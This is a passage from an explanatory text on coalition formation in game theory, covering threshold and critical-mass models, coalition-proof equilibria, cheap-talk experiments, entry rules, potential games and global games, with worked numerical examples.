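| Willing players if all six costs are 5.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Willing players if costs are 4.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first row of willing players satisfies the condition at three and nine members, and the second at three, six and nine. Each of these coalitions consists of the players with the lowest thresholds, so it contains every smaller coalition from the same row.

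This count does not work when it matters who has joined. Schmalensee's four telephone users formed two pairs, and each user wanted to talk only to their partner, so there were four equilibria. Ten people in five such pairs have 32, because each pair can join or stay out regardless of what the others do. The two passes would find only the empty and full coalitions.

The search between the results of the passes starts from the smallest equilibrium and forces one outsider to join. Others then join if they want to. If the forced player is now willing to stay, the coalition is another equilibrium. If not, the search forces in another outsider and continues. In the example with costs of 4.5 and 6.5, forcing player 4 into {1, 2, 3} attracts nobody. Forcing in player 5 as well attracts player 6, and all six are then willing to stay. Trying every outsider at every stage finds every equilibrium, because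 forcing in members of a self-sustaining coalition never attracts anyone from outside it. *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) presents a fast algorithm that finds every pure-strategy equilibrium in games with complementarity.

Two known equilibria can also be used to find others. Neary shows that if two self-sustaining coalitions merge and outsiders then join whenever they would benefit, the result is the smallest equilibrium that contains both. If instead only the shared members remain, and they leave whenever they would benefit, the result is the largest equilibrium inside both. In the six-player network, {A, B, C, F} and {C, D, E, F} share only C and F. C leaves because only one of its three neighbours remains, and then F leaves too. The largest equilibrium inside both coalitions is therefore the empty one.

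A full list is not always necessary. In *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, Wang (2024) studies which households in Indian villages to target so that more people take up microfinance. Wang judges each plan by welfare in its worst equilibrium and calculates it without listing the others. Wang found complementarity in 16 of 43 villages and estimated that, in those villages, the method would raise welfare by 116% on average compared with a local NGO's rule. Even the worst equilibrium under Wang's method was better than the best one under the NGO's rule.

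### Large populations and critical mass

In a large population, one person's own membership hardly affects the total, so a curve can replace the list of players. Let *x* be the share of the population that people expect to join, and let F(x) be the share who are willing to join if they expect *x*. In other words, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Expectations are correct when

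F(x) = x,

which is where the curve meets the diagonal on a graph of willing members against expected members.

Herbert Simon's 1954 study of election forecasts was one of the first models of this kind in the social sciences, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. If some voters prefer to back the winner, a published forecast can change the vote. Simon found that more than one forecast might come true if the public believed it.

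The curve is S-shaped when a few people have low thresholds, many have thresholds near the average and a few have high ones. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used such curves to study crowds that might riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the crowd that he or she would have to see rioting before joining in. If r(t) is the share rioting at time *t*, the share one period later is

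r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The curve then crosses the diagonal three times, at about 0.8%, just above 14% and almost 100%. The table shows how two crowds change if they start on either side of the middle crossing and people can leave as well as join.

| Period | Share taking part, starting at 14% | Share taking part, starting at 15% |
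|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 24.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 100.0% |

The middle crossing is unstable because the curve is steeper than the diagonal there. If people expect one more percentage point of the crowd to take part, about 2.3 points more become willing to, which raises expectations again. A small fall in expectations grows in the same way. At the outer crossings the curve is flatter than the diagonal, so a small disturbance dies out. The middle crossing is therefore the critical mass, like the 20% level in Rohlfs's model of a telephone service.

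The ten-player example also has a critical mass, although no coalition of that size is self-sustaining. If *c* is 5.5, a coalition of players 1 to 3 and two others tends to shrink, and one with four others tends to grow. With three others, making six members, the coalition can shrink or grow, depending on who moves first. Players 4 to 9 want to leave if they belong, since they see only five other members, and want to join if they don't, since they see six members.

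Granovetter asked where a crowd would settle if it started with no rioters, which amounts to running the join pass. He kept the average threshold at 25% and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2 points, the number of rioters in a crowd of 100 increases gradually to about six. At that point the two lower crossings merge and vanish, and the number jumps to nearly 100. Enough people now have low thresholds to bring in the rest, even though the average threshold is unchanged.

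In a smaller example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person riots alone, because nobody else will join a single rioter. Granovetter warned that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds are almost identical. The replacement adds a small self-sustaining coalition without removing the large one. If all 100 people were already rioting, each would see 99 others, which meets even the highest threshold.

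### When the larger coalition is better

If growth never harms anyone, a larger self-sustaining coalition is at least as good for everyone as a smaller one. With complementarity, it is enough to check the effect on outsiders. The gain from joining does not fall as the coalition grows, so a new member must help existing members at least as much as outsiders. If outsiders are no worse off, members can't be either. Milgrom and Roberts use this condition to rank equilibria. They also give the opposite condition, under which growth makes members worse off, and therefore outsiders too, so the smaller equilibrium is better for everyone.

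In the ten-player example, outsiders always get nothing, so nobody prefers the small coalition. But this conclusion depends on the level of the payoffs, which the list of equilibria doesn't show. Suppose that each member also lowers the payoff of every other player, inside or outside the coalition, by *h*, perhaps through noise or pollution. This reduces the payoffs from joining and from staying out by the same amount, so the gains from joining and the equilibria stay the same. The table gives each player's payoff in the small coalition and then in the large one, when *c* is 5.5.

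| Player | No harm | *h* = 0.25 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, then 8.5 | 2, then 6.5 | −1.5, then −7.5 |
| 2 | 1.5, then 7.5 | 1, then 5.5 | −2.5, then −8.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, then 6.5 | 0, then 4.5 | −3.5, then −9.5 |
| 4 to 9, each | 0, then 2.5 | −0.75, then 0.5 | −6, then −13.5 |
| 10 | 0, then 0 | −0.75, then −2.25 | −6, then −18 |

With no harm, nine players prefer the large coalition and player 10 doesn't care. With a harm of 0.25, the same nine still prefer it, but player 10 is worse off. With a harm of 2, everyone would be better off in the small coalition, but nobody in the large one gains by leaving. Schelling's example of visible weapons involves the same trap.

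New technology can divide players in a similar way. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the equilibrium with the widest adoption is best for people whom the old technology served badly and worst for those whom it served well. No equilibrium is then better for everyone than another.

Even when everybody prefers the largest equilibrium to the others, an outcome that is not an equilibrium may be better still. In the original example, player 10 would lose 3 by joining players 1 to 9, but each of them would gain 1. If each of the nine paid 0.4 to player 10, all ten would be better off. Without these payments, player 10 stays out.

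### Counting oneself, and trusting the mixed equilibrium

A player's gain from joining depends on the number of other members, but it is easy to count the player as well. In the ten-player example, the large coalition has nine members, and comparing *c* with nine would make it seem stable at *c* = 8.5. In fact, each of players 4 to 9 has only eight other members to count and would gain 0.5 by leaving. Similarly, if a new member is counted as one of his or her own partners, the small coalition would seem to attract more members at *c* = 3.5. The mistake raises both limits by one, from 3 and 8 to 4 and 9.

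Using total membership for both members and outsiders can also make a coalition look like an equilibrium when it is not. If *c* is 5, a coalition of players 1 to 5 is not an equilibrium, because players 4 and 5 each need five partners but have only four, so each would gain 1 by leaving. The coalition seems balanced only when its total membership of five is compared with the five partners that players 4 to 9 need. The middle crossing of an S-curve involves the same approximation, which does little harm in a population of a million but can give the wrong answer in a group of ten.

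Another common error is to treat a mixed equilibrium, in which some players leave their choice to chance, as a compromise between the small and large coalitions. In the ten-player example there is exactly one when *c* is between 3 and 8. Players 1 to 3 join, player 10 stays out, and each of players 4 to 9 joins with probability *p*. Each of these six expects to see the three certain members and 5*p* others, and must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so

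3 + 5p = c, or p = (c − 3)/5.

If *c* is 5.5, each of the six players joins with probability *p* = 0.5. The resulting coalition is self-sustaining only if all six join or none do, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. Otherwise, at least one player would want to switch after seeing the result. The equilibrium also responds to cost in the wrong direction. If *c* rises to 6.5, *p* rises to 0.7, so players are more likely to join when membership costs more.

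The mixed equilibrium is also unstable. Suppose each of the six thinks that the others will join with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Each now expects 5.55 members, so all six join. After seeing everyone join, they have no reason to lower their expectations, so they join again the next time. If they had started from 0.49, all six would have stayed out.

Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* that this happens in general when complementarity is strict. They assume that players choose what is best given their current beliefs, and that players don't expect less joining after seeing others join at least as much as they had thought possible. Many standard models of learning satisfy both assumptions, but players who deliberately try to influence one another's future choices may not.

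Letting players randomize does not widen the range of possible outcomes either. In *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, Echenique (2003) shows that when each player's choices lie on a single scale, the smallest and largest equilibria involve no randomizing. The probability *p* still measures how confident players need to be that others will join. At *c* = 4, each of players 4 to 9 will join if they think each of the other five is more than 20% likely to join. At *c* = 7, the threshold is 80%.

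## Predicting the outcome when players can talk, move in turn or set entry rules

A self-sustaining coalition only has to withstand a change by one player at a time. When *c* is 6.5 in the ten-player example, {1, 2, 3} is self-sustaining because a fourth member would have only three fellow members and lose 3.5. But if players 4 to 9 can meet beforehand, they can agree to join together. Each would still lose 0.5 if only four of them joined, but would gain 0.5 if five did, because each would then have seven fellow members. The sixth would then want to join too, and all six would earn 1.5 each. For any *c* below 8, the six can earn 8 − *c* each by joining together, so the small coalition lasts only if they cannot coordinate.

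### Agreements that survive joint moves

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a demanding test called strong Nash equilibrium. An outcome passes if no group of players, of any size, could change their choices together and all be better off while everyone else's choices stay the same. The large coalition in the example passes this test for every *c* below 8, because members who leave get nothing, those who stay behind lose partners, and player 10 cannot gain by joining.

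Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the earlier free-rider problem, the outcome where everyone stays out is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because A and B would both gain by joining together. No other outcome is one either, because someone who has joined would gain by leaving.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A group's plan to deviate counts only if the group would carry it out. The definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

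- With one player, the coalition-proof choice is simply the best one.
- With more players, an agreement is self-enforcing if each smaller group's part in it is coalition-proof when everybody else keeps to the agreement.
- A self-enforcing agreement is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement would make all the players better off.

In the free-rider problem, staying out is coalition-proof, because A and B would each break an agreement to join.

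The two tests can also give different results in the ten-player example. In the earlier version where each member lowers every other player's payoff by 2, players 1, 2 and 3 all have negative payoffs in the small coalition and would get zero if they disbanded it, so it is not a strong Nash equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because player 1 would rejoin once the others had left.

Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, studied which equilibrium survives joint moves under complementarity. If nobody is harmed when others join, the surviving equilibrium is the largest one. To see why, let *L* be the largest equilibrium, and suppose a group moves from *L* to another coalition *T* and no member of the group then wants to reverse their own move.

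*T* cannot contain anyone from outside *L*. If it did, everyone in *T* or *L* would be willing to belong to the two combined, and letting more outsiders join would produce an equilibrium larger than *L*. So the group can only have shrunk the coalition. No member gains by leaving *L* on their own, and leaving with others is no better, because the remaining coalition is smaller and growth never hurts outsiders.

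An earlier working paper by Milgrom and Roberts, *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, also covers the case where each player's payoff falls when others join. The only strongly coalition-proof equilibrium is then the smallest one, instead of the largest as when payoffs rise. In the example with a harm of 2, players 4 to 9 would leave the large coalition together, raising their payoffs from −13.5 to −6.

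Players who can talk may also coordinate by tossing a coin, and Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue that a theory of joint moves should allow for this. The largest equilibrium still survives when growth harms no one, according to *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002), which summarizes Milgrom and Roberts's result.

Joint moves may rule out far fewer outcomes when the coalition provides a public good. For one such game, *Coalition-proof Equilibria in a Voluntary Participation Game* (Shinohara, 2010) gives a condition under which an equilibrium is coalition-proof whenever no other equilibrium is better for everyone. Several equilibria can meet that standard if players disagree about who should contribute.

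### Is a promise to join worth anything?

Coalition-proofness assumes that players who agree on a better equilibrium will trust one another to play it. Aumann challenged this assumption in 1990. A player who wants others to join, whether or not she plans to join herself, has reason to promise to join either way, so the others can't infer her plan from her promise.

Baliga and Morris illustrate the argument with two firms. Investing costs each firm 90 and brings it 100 if both invest. One firm's investment also changes the other's profit by *x*, whether or not the other invests. A promise to invest is "self-committing" if a firm that expects the other to believe its promise wants to keep it. Aumann required a promise to be "self-signalling" too, so that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. If *x* is positive, the promise fails this requirement, because a firm that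 doubts the other will invest may decide not to invest itself but still promise to, hoping to gain *x*.

In a joining game, the incentive to make false promises therefore depends on whether the coalition benefits outsiders. In the ten-player example it does not, so player 4 gains nothing from a false promise if they plan to stay out. Now suppose each member also gives 0.2 to every other player, inside or outside the coalition. The gains from joining and the equilibria don't change, and the large coalition is still coalition-proof. But player 4 now gains 0.2 for each person they persuade to join with a false promise.

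Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with students in Manchester. Each player in a pair could make a risky choice, equivalent to joining, which paid 1,000 points if the other player also made it and nothing otherwise. The games differed in what the safe choice paid. Both players announced their intentions before choosing.

| | Safe payoff does not depend on partner | Safe payoff is higher if partner joins |
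|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff if partner stays out | 800 | 700 |
| Safe payoff if partner joins | 800 | 900 |
| Both joined, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both joined, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both joined after both promised to | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

Players promised to join about equally often in the two games, but kept their promises far more often in the first, where they had nothing to gain from misleading their partners. This strongly supports Aumann's objection, although the second game was also slightly riskier. Joining is the better choice in the second game only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to join, compared with 80% in the first.

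Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's argument is compelling if people decide what to do before deciding what to say, but less clear if they speak first. In that case, someone who expects to be believed has a good reason to keep their promise. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later agreed that Aumann's objection was strong but still expected talk to help.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the point about timing in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message, and players who chose the safe option always earned more if their partners took the risk. When senders wrote before choosing, both players took the risk in 86% of pairings, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. The result was almost the same in the version with a threshold of 87.5%, so risk alone does not explain why promises failed in Manchester. Messages helped much less when senders had to choose before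 writing.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which most senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of those did. Writing a promise was evidently not enough to make participants keep it. The Manchester players exchanged simultaneous messages by computer, which is one of several differences between the two experiments that might explain their results. Together, the experiments suggest that outsiders' benefits make promises less reliable but not always useless.

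Even credible promises may not lead to the better equilibrium. In a third game, Clark and colleagues paid safe players 900 if their partners also played safe but only 700 if their partners took the risk, so nobody planning to play safe had a reason to promise to take the risk. When both players promised to take it, they did so 18 times out of 25. But players made that promise in fewer than half of all announcements, probably because playing safe together already paid almost as much as taking the risk together.

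### Joining in a fixed order

Players may be able to reach the large coalition without promises if they decide publicly, one after another. Suppose players 1 to 10 in the example choose in that order, decisions are final, and *c* is again 6.5. Player 10 will stay out whatever happens, so the reasoning starts with player 9, who joins if at least seven others already have.

Player 8 needs only six earlier members, because by joining, player 8 brings the total to seven and player 9 follows. Player 7 needs five, since players 8 and 9 will both follow. Continuing backwards gives the number of earlier members that each player needs:

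| Player deciding | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier members needed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Players 1 to 3 join because they benefit even if nobody follows. Player 4 then sees three members, one more than it needs to join, so it joins too. Players 5 to 9 follow, forming the large coalition.

The outcome is the same for every *c* below 8, whatever order the players move in. Even if player 9 decided first, they would join an empty coalition, knowing that the other eight would follow. Moving in turn lets early players influence later ones, which they cannot do when everyone chooses at once. No player has to trust a promise, but early players have to be confident about the costs and reasoning of later ones.

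Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of standardization can trap an industry in an inferior standard. They found that this cannot happen if firms have identical preferences and complete information. If information is incomplete, the industry may fail to switch even when switching would be better, a failure they call "excess inertia".

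The ten-player example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of players 4 to 9 has a 20% chance of having a cost of 12 instead of 6.5, independently of the others, and only that player knows their own cost. A high-cost player never joins. Players still decide in order, from 1 to 10.

If player 4 has the low cost and joins, one high-cost player among the next five need not ruin the coalition, because seven fellow members are enough. But a high-cost player early in the order can still ruin it. If player 5 stays out, players 6 to 9 must all join for player 4 to gain. Even if player 6 joined, a low-cost player 7 would stay out, because joining would bring a 64% chance of gaining 0.5, a 16% chance of losing 0.5 and a 20% chance of losing 1.5, for an average loss of 0.06. Player 6 foresees this and stays out too, leaving player 4 with only three fellow members and a loss of 3.5.

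Player 4 would lose 0.54 on average by joining, so player 4 stays out, as do all the later players. Yet there is a 66% chance that at least five of the six have low costs and would have gained by joining together. If the chance of a high cost were only 10%, player 4 would expect to gain 0.61 and would join.

### Talking about private costs

Players might avoid this inertia by revealing their costs before anyone joins. Whether they can do so also depends on what outsiders gain. In the ten-player example, a high-cost player gets nothing from staying outside a larger coalition, so it has no reason to lie about its cost. If outsiders benefited, the player would claim a low cost so that others would join.

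Baliga and Morris prove the point in their investment game without assuming any special rule about which promises people believe. Suppose that the second firm has a cost of 90, and everyone knows it. The first has a cost of 90 with probability 4/5 and a cost of 110 with probability 1/5. A firm with the higher cost never invests. Without communication, the second firm's average payoff from investing is at most

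(4/5) × 10 − (1/5) × 90 = −10,

so neither firm invests.

Now suppose the first firm can announce its cost. If *x* is −1, a high-cost firm is worse off when the other invests, so it tells the truth. Both firms can then invest whenever the first has a low cost. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm wants the other to invest and would claim to have a low cost, so no announcement is believable and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Raising *x* from −1 to +1 makes joint investment better for both firms but prevents it. Only the sign of *x* for the high-cost firm matters, because that firm stays out in any case.

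Communication can work better when the main uncertainty is about which shared outcome people prefer. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study games in which players know only their own preferences, and look for equilibria that further talk would not change. In these equilibria, players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer if there is one. They reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly.

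### Changing the rules of entry

A minimum-participation clause lets players commit to joining only if enough others do. Suppose players in the example sign an agreement that takes effect only if at least *M* sign, and otherwise everyone gets zero. With *c* at 6.5, a minimum of eight makes signing safe for players 4 to 9, since each would have at least seven partners if the agreement took effect. A minimum of seven would not make signing safe for them, because a player who signed might have only six partners and lose 0.5.

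With a minimum of eight or nine, the large coalition is an equilibrium and signing can never hurt players 1 to 9. The clause still leaves many bad equilibria. If nobody else signs, one signature makes no difference, so a player has no positive reason to sign. But these equilibria depend on players refusing to sign even though signing cannot hurt them. The clause also prevents players 1 to 3 from starting their own small coalition. A minimum of ten would be worse still, because player 10 would never sign and the agreement could never take effect.

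Such a clause can also help with free riding. If the agreement between A and B in the earlier free-rider problem takes effect only when both sign, each gets 1 by signing and 0 by withdrawing, because withdrawing also cancels the other player's contribution. Signing by both players therefore becomes an equilibrium.

This works only if the players would abandon an agreement that falls short. Suppose the minimum is nine in the ten-player example and player 9 refuses to sign. The other eight would still gain by going ahead, so they would be tempted to waive the clause. But player 9 would get nothing as an outsider, so it has no reason to refuse. If outsiders benefited enough, players might refuse to sign, hoping the others would go ahead without them.

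Requiring the consent of existing members, by contrast, can add self-sustaining coalitions but cannot remove any, because it only blocks some outsiders from joining. It changes nothing in the ten-player example, where each new member brings the others a benefit of 1, so they never refuse. In the earlier example with crowding, an open coalition can sustain itself at five firms, and the consent rule makes a coalition of four self-sustaining too. Each of the four members gets 3 but would get only 2 if a fifth firm joined, so they would turn away a firm that wanted to join.

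Negotiators can also postpone an agreement if too few countries sign. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) studies this possibility for treaties that benefit outsiders. In the model, countries can sign only one long-term agreement, and they negotiate again in the next period if they do not sign now. One country's withdrawal may then delay the treaty instead of making it slightly smaller, which makes free riding less attractive.

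The earlier treaty with a hundred countries, in which a cut costs 2.5 and benefits every country by 1, shows how much this can matter. Only three countries sign if they negotiate once. Now suppose they can try again next year, everyone knows which *k* countries are expected to sign, and a payoff next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. If one of the *k* withdraws, the others prefer to wait when

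(k − 1) − 2.5 < d(k − 2.5).

The left side is what each country would get per year from the smaller treaty, and the right side is the value of getting the full treaty a year later. When *d* is 0.95, any treaty of three to 22 countries can last. When *d* is 0.99, even a treaty of all 100 countries can.

Delay therefore adds large equilibria without removing the small one, at least when countries know who is expected to sign. If they expect only three signatories next year, they have no reason to hold out for more. Kováč and Schmidt also study a version in which chance determines the signatories in each round. A country that signs in this version gives up the chance to free ride later, so patient countries accept only a large treaty. Both versions assume that early signatories cannot start a small treaty and enlarge it later.

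### When joint moves leave several networks in place

Joint moves are less decisive when players can choose between competing networks. Ambrus and Argenziano (2009), in *Asymmetric Networks in Two-Sided Markets*, study platforms that connect two groups, such as employers and job seekers. They use a requirement called coalitional rationalizability, under which groups of players rule out choices when doing so is in every member's interest, then repeat the reasoning with the choices that remain.

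If one network is cheaper for both groups, this reasoning leads everyone who joins a network to choose that one. If one is cheaper for employers and the other for job seekers, there may be no obvious choice, and people can fail to coordinate even when everyone would gain from it. In these markets, the requirement is weaker than coalition-proofness. Ambrus and Argenziano consider the weaker requirement reasonable when there are many participants.

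Networks of unequal size can coexist if users differ enough in how much they value a network. Suppose each side of a market has 100 users, of whom 20 are keen and would pay up to $100 to reach everybody on the other side, and 80 are casual and would pay up to $13. Reaching only some of the other side is worth proportionally less. The company that runs the market can open two networks, charge one side $62.60 and the other $2.60 on the first, and reverse these prices on the second.

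Keen users then join the network that is expensive for their side, where they meet 80 casual users from the other side. Casual users join the one that is cheap for their side and meet 20 keen users. The company earns $2,920, compared with at most $2,600 from a single network. The users cannot profitably gather on either network at these prices, because casual users on the expensive side would pay $62.60 for something worth at most $13 to them. The total value to users before fees is $3,616 with two networks, compared with $6,080 if everyone joined one.

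Ambrus and Argenziano found a similar pattern in American online recruitment in 2004. Monster had 56 million résumés to CareerBuilder's 13 million, but CareerBuilder had more job postings. Employers paid $950 for two weeks' access to Monster's national database and $500 for CareerBuilder's. Ambrus and Argenziano report that their main conclusions would also hold under the stronger requirement of coalition-proofness, so differences of this kind do not depend on choosing the weaker one.

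## Predicting the outcome when players are unsure what others will do

Players who cannot talk, or who do not trust what they hear, have to guess how many others will join. In the ten-player example with *c* = 6.5, players 4 to 9 would all gain from the large coalition, but each may still find joining too risky.

### Two players and risk dominance

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test called risk dominance for choosing between two equilibria. In the earlier coordination problem, player A gains 2 by joining if B joins and loses 1 if B stays out, so joining is better for A if B is more than 1/3 likely to join. The same is true for B. Joining is therefore the better choice over a wider range of beliefs than staying out, and the equilibrium in which both join is risk-dominant. When two players are identical, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is better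 for each player if the other decides by tossing a coin.

Players may also differ in how confident they need to be. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of the other joining at which players 1 and 2 are indifferent. Harsanyi and Selten's condition for joining to be risk-dominant is then

p₁p₂ < (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ < 1, as Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, points out. If one player needs 20% confidence and the other needs 70%, joining is risk-dominant, even though the second player would stay out if the first tossed a coin.

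The risk-dominant equilibrium can be worse for both players. For example, in the Manchester game with a fixed safe payoff, players needed to be more than 80% confident in their partners to take the risk. Playing safe was therefore risk-dominant, and pairs without messages almost never reached the better outcome.

### Many identical players

With *n* identical players, the corresponding rule is to treat every number of other joiners, from 0 to n − 1, as equally likely. A player joins if the average gain is positive:

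[g(0) + g(1) + … + g(n − 1)] / n > 0.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that people should assign equal probabilities to events when they have no reason to think one is more likely than another. In the first clean-energy example, the gains from switching were −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3. They average −1, so the rule predicts that no country will switch, although all five would be better off if they all did.

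Treating every number of joiners as equally likely is different from supposing that each of the other players tosses a coin. Suppose that each of five players gains 5 by joining if the other four all join, and loses 1 by joining otherwise. If the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, the average gain from joining is 0.2, so a player joins. If the others toss coins, all four join with probability 1/16, and a player who joins loses 0.625 on average.

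Morris and Shin apply the rule to lenders who must decide whether to renew loans to a firm. A lender who renews gets 1 if the firm's project survives and nothing if it fails. A lender who withdraws gets the value of the collateral, say 0.4. The project survives if no more than a share *s* of the lenders withdraw. If every share of lenders withdrawing is equally likely, the project survives with probability *s*, so lenders renew when *s* is above 0.4.

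Now suppose the collateral is worth 0.6. A project that could survive losing half its lenders would have kept all its lenders before, but now they all leave. Better collateral protects a lender if the project fails, but it also makes failure more likely by making withdrawal more attractive.

### The potential

When players differ, the averaging rule may not apply directly. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced a more general tool. A potential is a single function *P* of the coalition whose change, whenever a player joins, equals that player's gain:

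P(S ∪ {i}) − P(S) = g_i(S).

In the ten-player example, the potential is the number of pairs of members minus the sum of the members' costs. A player who joins *m* others creates *m* new pairs and adds their own cost, so the potential changes by *m* minus that cost, which is the player's gain from joining.

The small coalition {1, 2, 3} has three pairs and total costs of 1.5, so its potential is 1.5. The large coalition {1, …, 9} has 36 pairs and total costs of 1.5 + 6*c*, so its potential is 34.5 − 6*c*. The large coalition has the higher potential exactly when *c* is below 5.5.

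The table shows the potential as players join in order from 1 to 10.

| Members | *c* = 4.5 | *c* = 5.5 | *c* = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −7.5 |

Each self-sustaining coalition is a peak of the potential, because the potential would fall if any single player joined or left. Choosing the coalition with the highest potential means choosing the highest of these peaks.

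The figure of 5.5 also follows from the averaging rule, if players apply it only to choices that are in doubt. Players 1 to 3 are certain to join and player 10 is certain to stay out, so each of players 4 to 9 expects between three and eight other members. The average of the whole numbers from 3 to 8 is 5.5. Treating every number from 0 to 9 as equally likely would incorrectly give 4.5.

The highest peak can also lie between the smallest and largest equilibria. Suppose players 4 to 6 have a cost of 3.5 and players 7 to 9 a cost of 7.5, so the average is still 5.5. Coalitions of three, six and nine are all self-sustaining, with potentials of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so the prediction is a coalition of six.

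Games with identical players always have a potential, which for *m* members is g(0) + g(1) + … + g(m − 1). The full coalition has a higher potential than the empty one exactly when the average gain is positive, so the two rules agree. When players differ, a potential exists only if, for every pair, each player's membership changes the other's gain from joining by the same amount. If player 1's membership raised player 2's gain from joining by 2, but player 2's membership raised player 1's by only 1, the total gain would depend on who joined first, so the game would have no potential.

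The potential does not measure welfare. When *c* is 6.5, the small coalition has the higher potential, but its members earn 4.5 in total, while the large coalition's members earn 31.5. Total payoffs count the benefit from each pair twice, once for each member, while the potential counts it once, because a player deciding whether to join considers only their own benefit. For every *c* between 5.5 and 8, the small coalition has the higher potential even though every member of the large coalition prefers it to the small one. Coalition-proofness predicts the large coalition in this range, because it assumes players can plan a joint move.

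The potential can also be highest for a coalition that is too large. In the earlier variation where each member harms every other player by 2, the potential is unchanged. When *c* is 5, it is therefore still highest for the large coalition, although everyone would be better off with the small one.

### How small doubts spread

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) gave a reason to treat every number of joiners as equally likely in games with two players and two choices. In a global game, players don't know the payoffs exactly, and each sees a private signal with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that as the errors shrink, players who rule out bad choices step by step end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

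Morris and Shin illustrate the argument with two players who can invest in a project. A player who invests gets *θ* if the other also invests and *θ* − 1 otherwise. A player who stays out gets 0. If both players knew *θ*, they would invest whenever it was above 1 and stay out whenever it was below 0. If it was between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out would be equilibria.

Now suppose that each player instead sees *θ* plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and has no other information about *θ*. A player with signal *x* expects *θ* to be *x*, so investing brings on average

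x − (the probability that the other stays out).

A player with a signal below 0 stays out whatever the other player does. A player with a signal of 0.05 would invest if the other were certain to invest. But the other's signal has a 36% chance of being below 0, which would keep the other out, so the expected payoff from investing at 0.05 is at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31. The same reasoning rules out investing at every signal below about 0.15.

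Both players can work this out, so each knows that the other will stay out at signals below 0.15, not just below 0. This rules out investing below 0.25, and so on. A matching argument starts from signals above 1, where investing is better whatever the other does.

| Step | Players stay out below | Players invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
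| 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two sides meet at 0.5. A player with that signal thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so investing gives an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Smaller errors make each step shorter but don't change the meeting point.

The result holds even when both players are almost certain that investing together would benefit them. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.01 and both players see a signal of 0.4. By Morris and Shin's formula, each is at least 99% sure that *θ* is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is that sure, and so on for six levels. If this chain never ended, it would be common knowledge that *θ* was above 0.2, and investing would be a reasonable choice for both. But the chain does end, and staying out is the only choice that survives the elimination.

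With more players, the elimination leads to the averaging rule. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how it ranks among all the signals, so every number of others is equally likely to have a higher one. Heijmans proves this for independent errors spread evenly over a range. Let *q* be the chance that any one of the others sees a signal above the cutoff. This depends on the true payoffs, and to a player at the cutoff, every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that exactly *m* of the N − 1 others see a higher signal is therefore

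C(N − 1, m) × ∫₀¹ q^m (1 − q)^(N − 1 − m) dq = 1/N,

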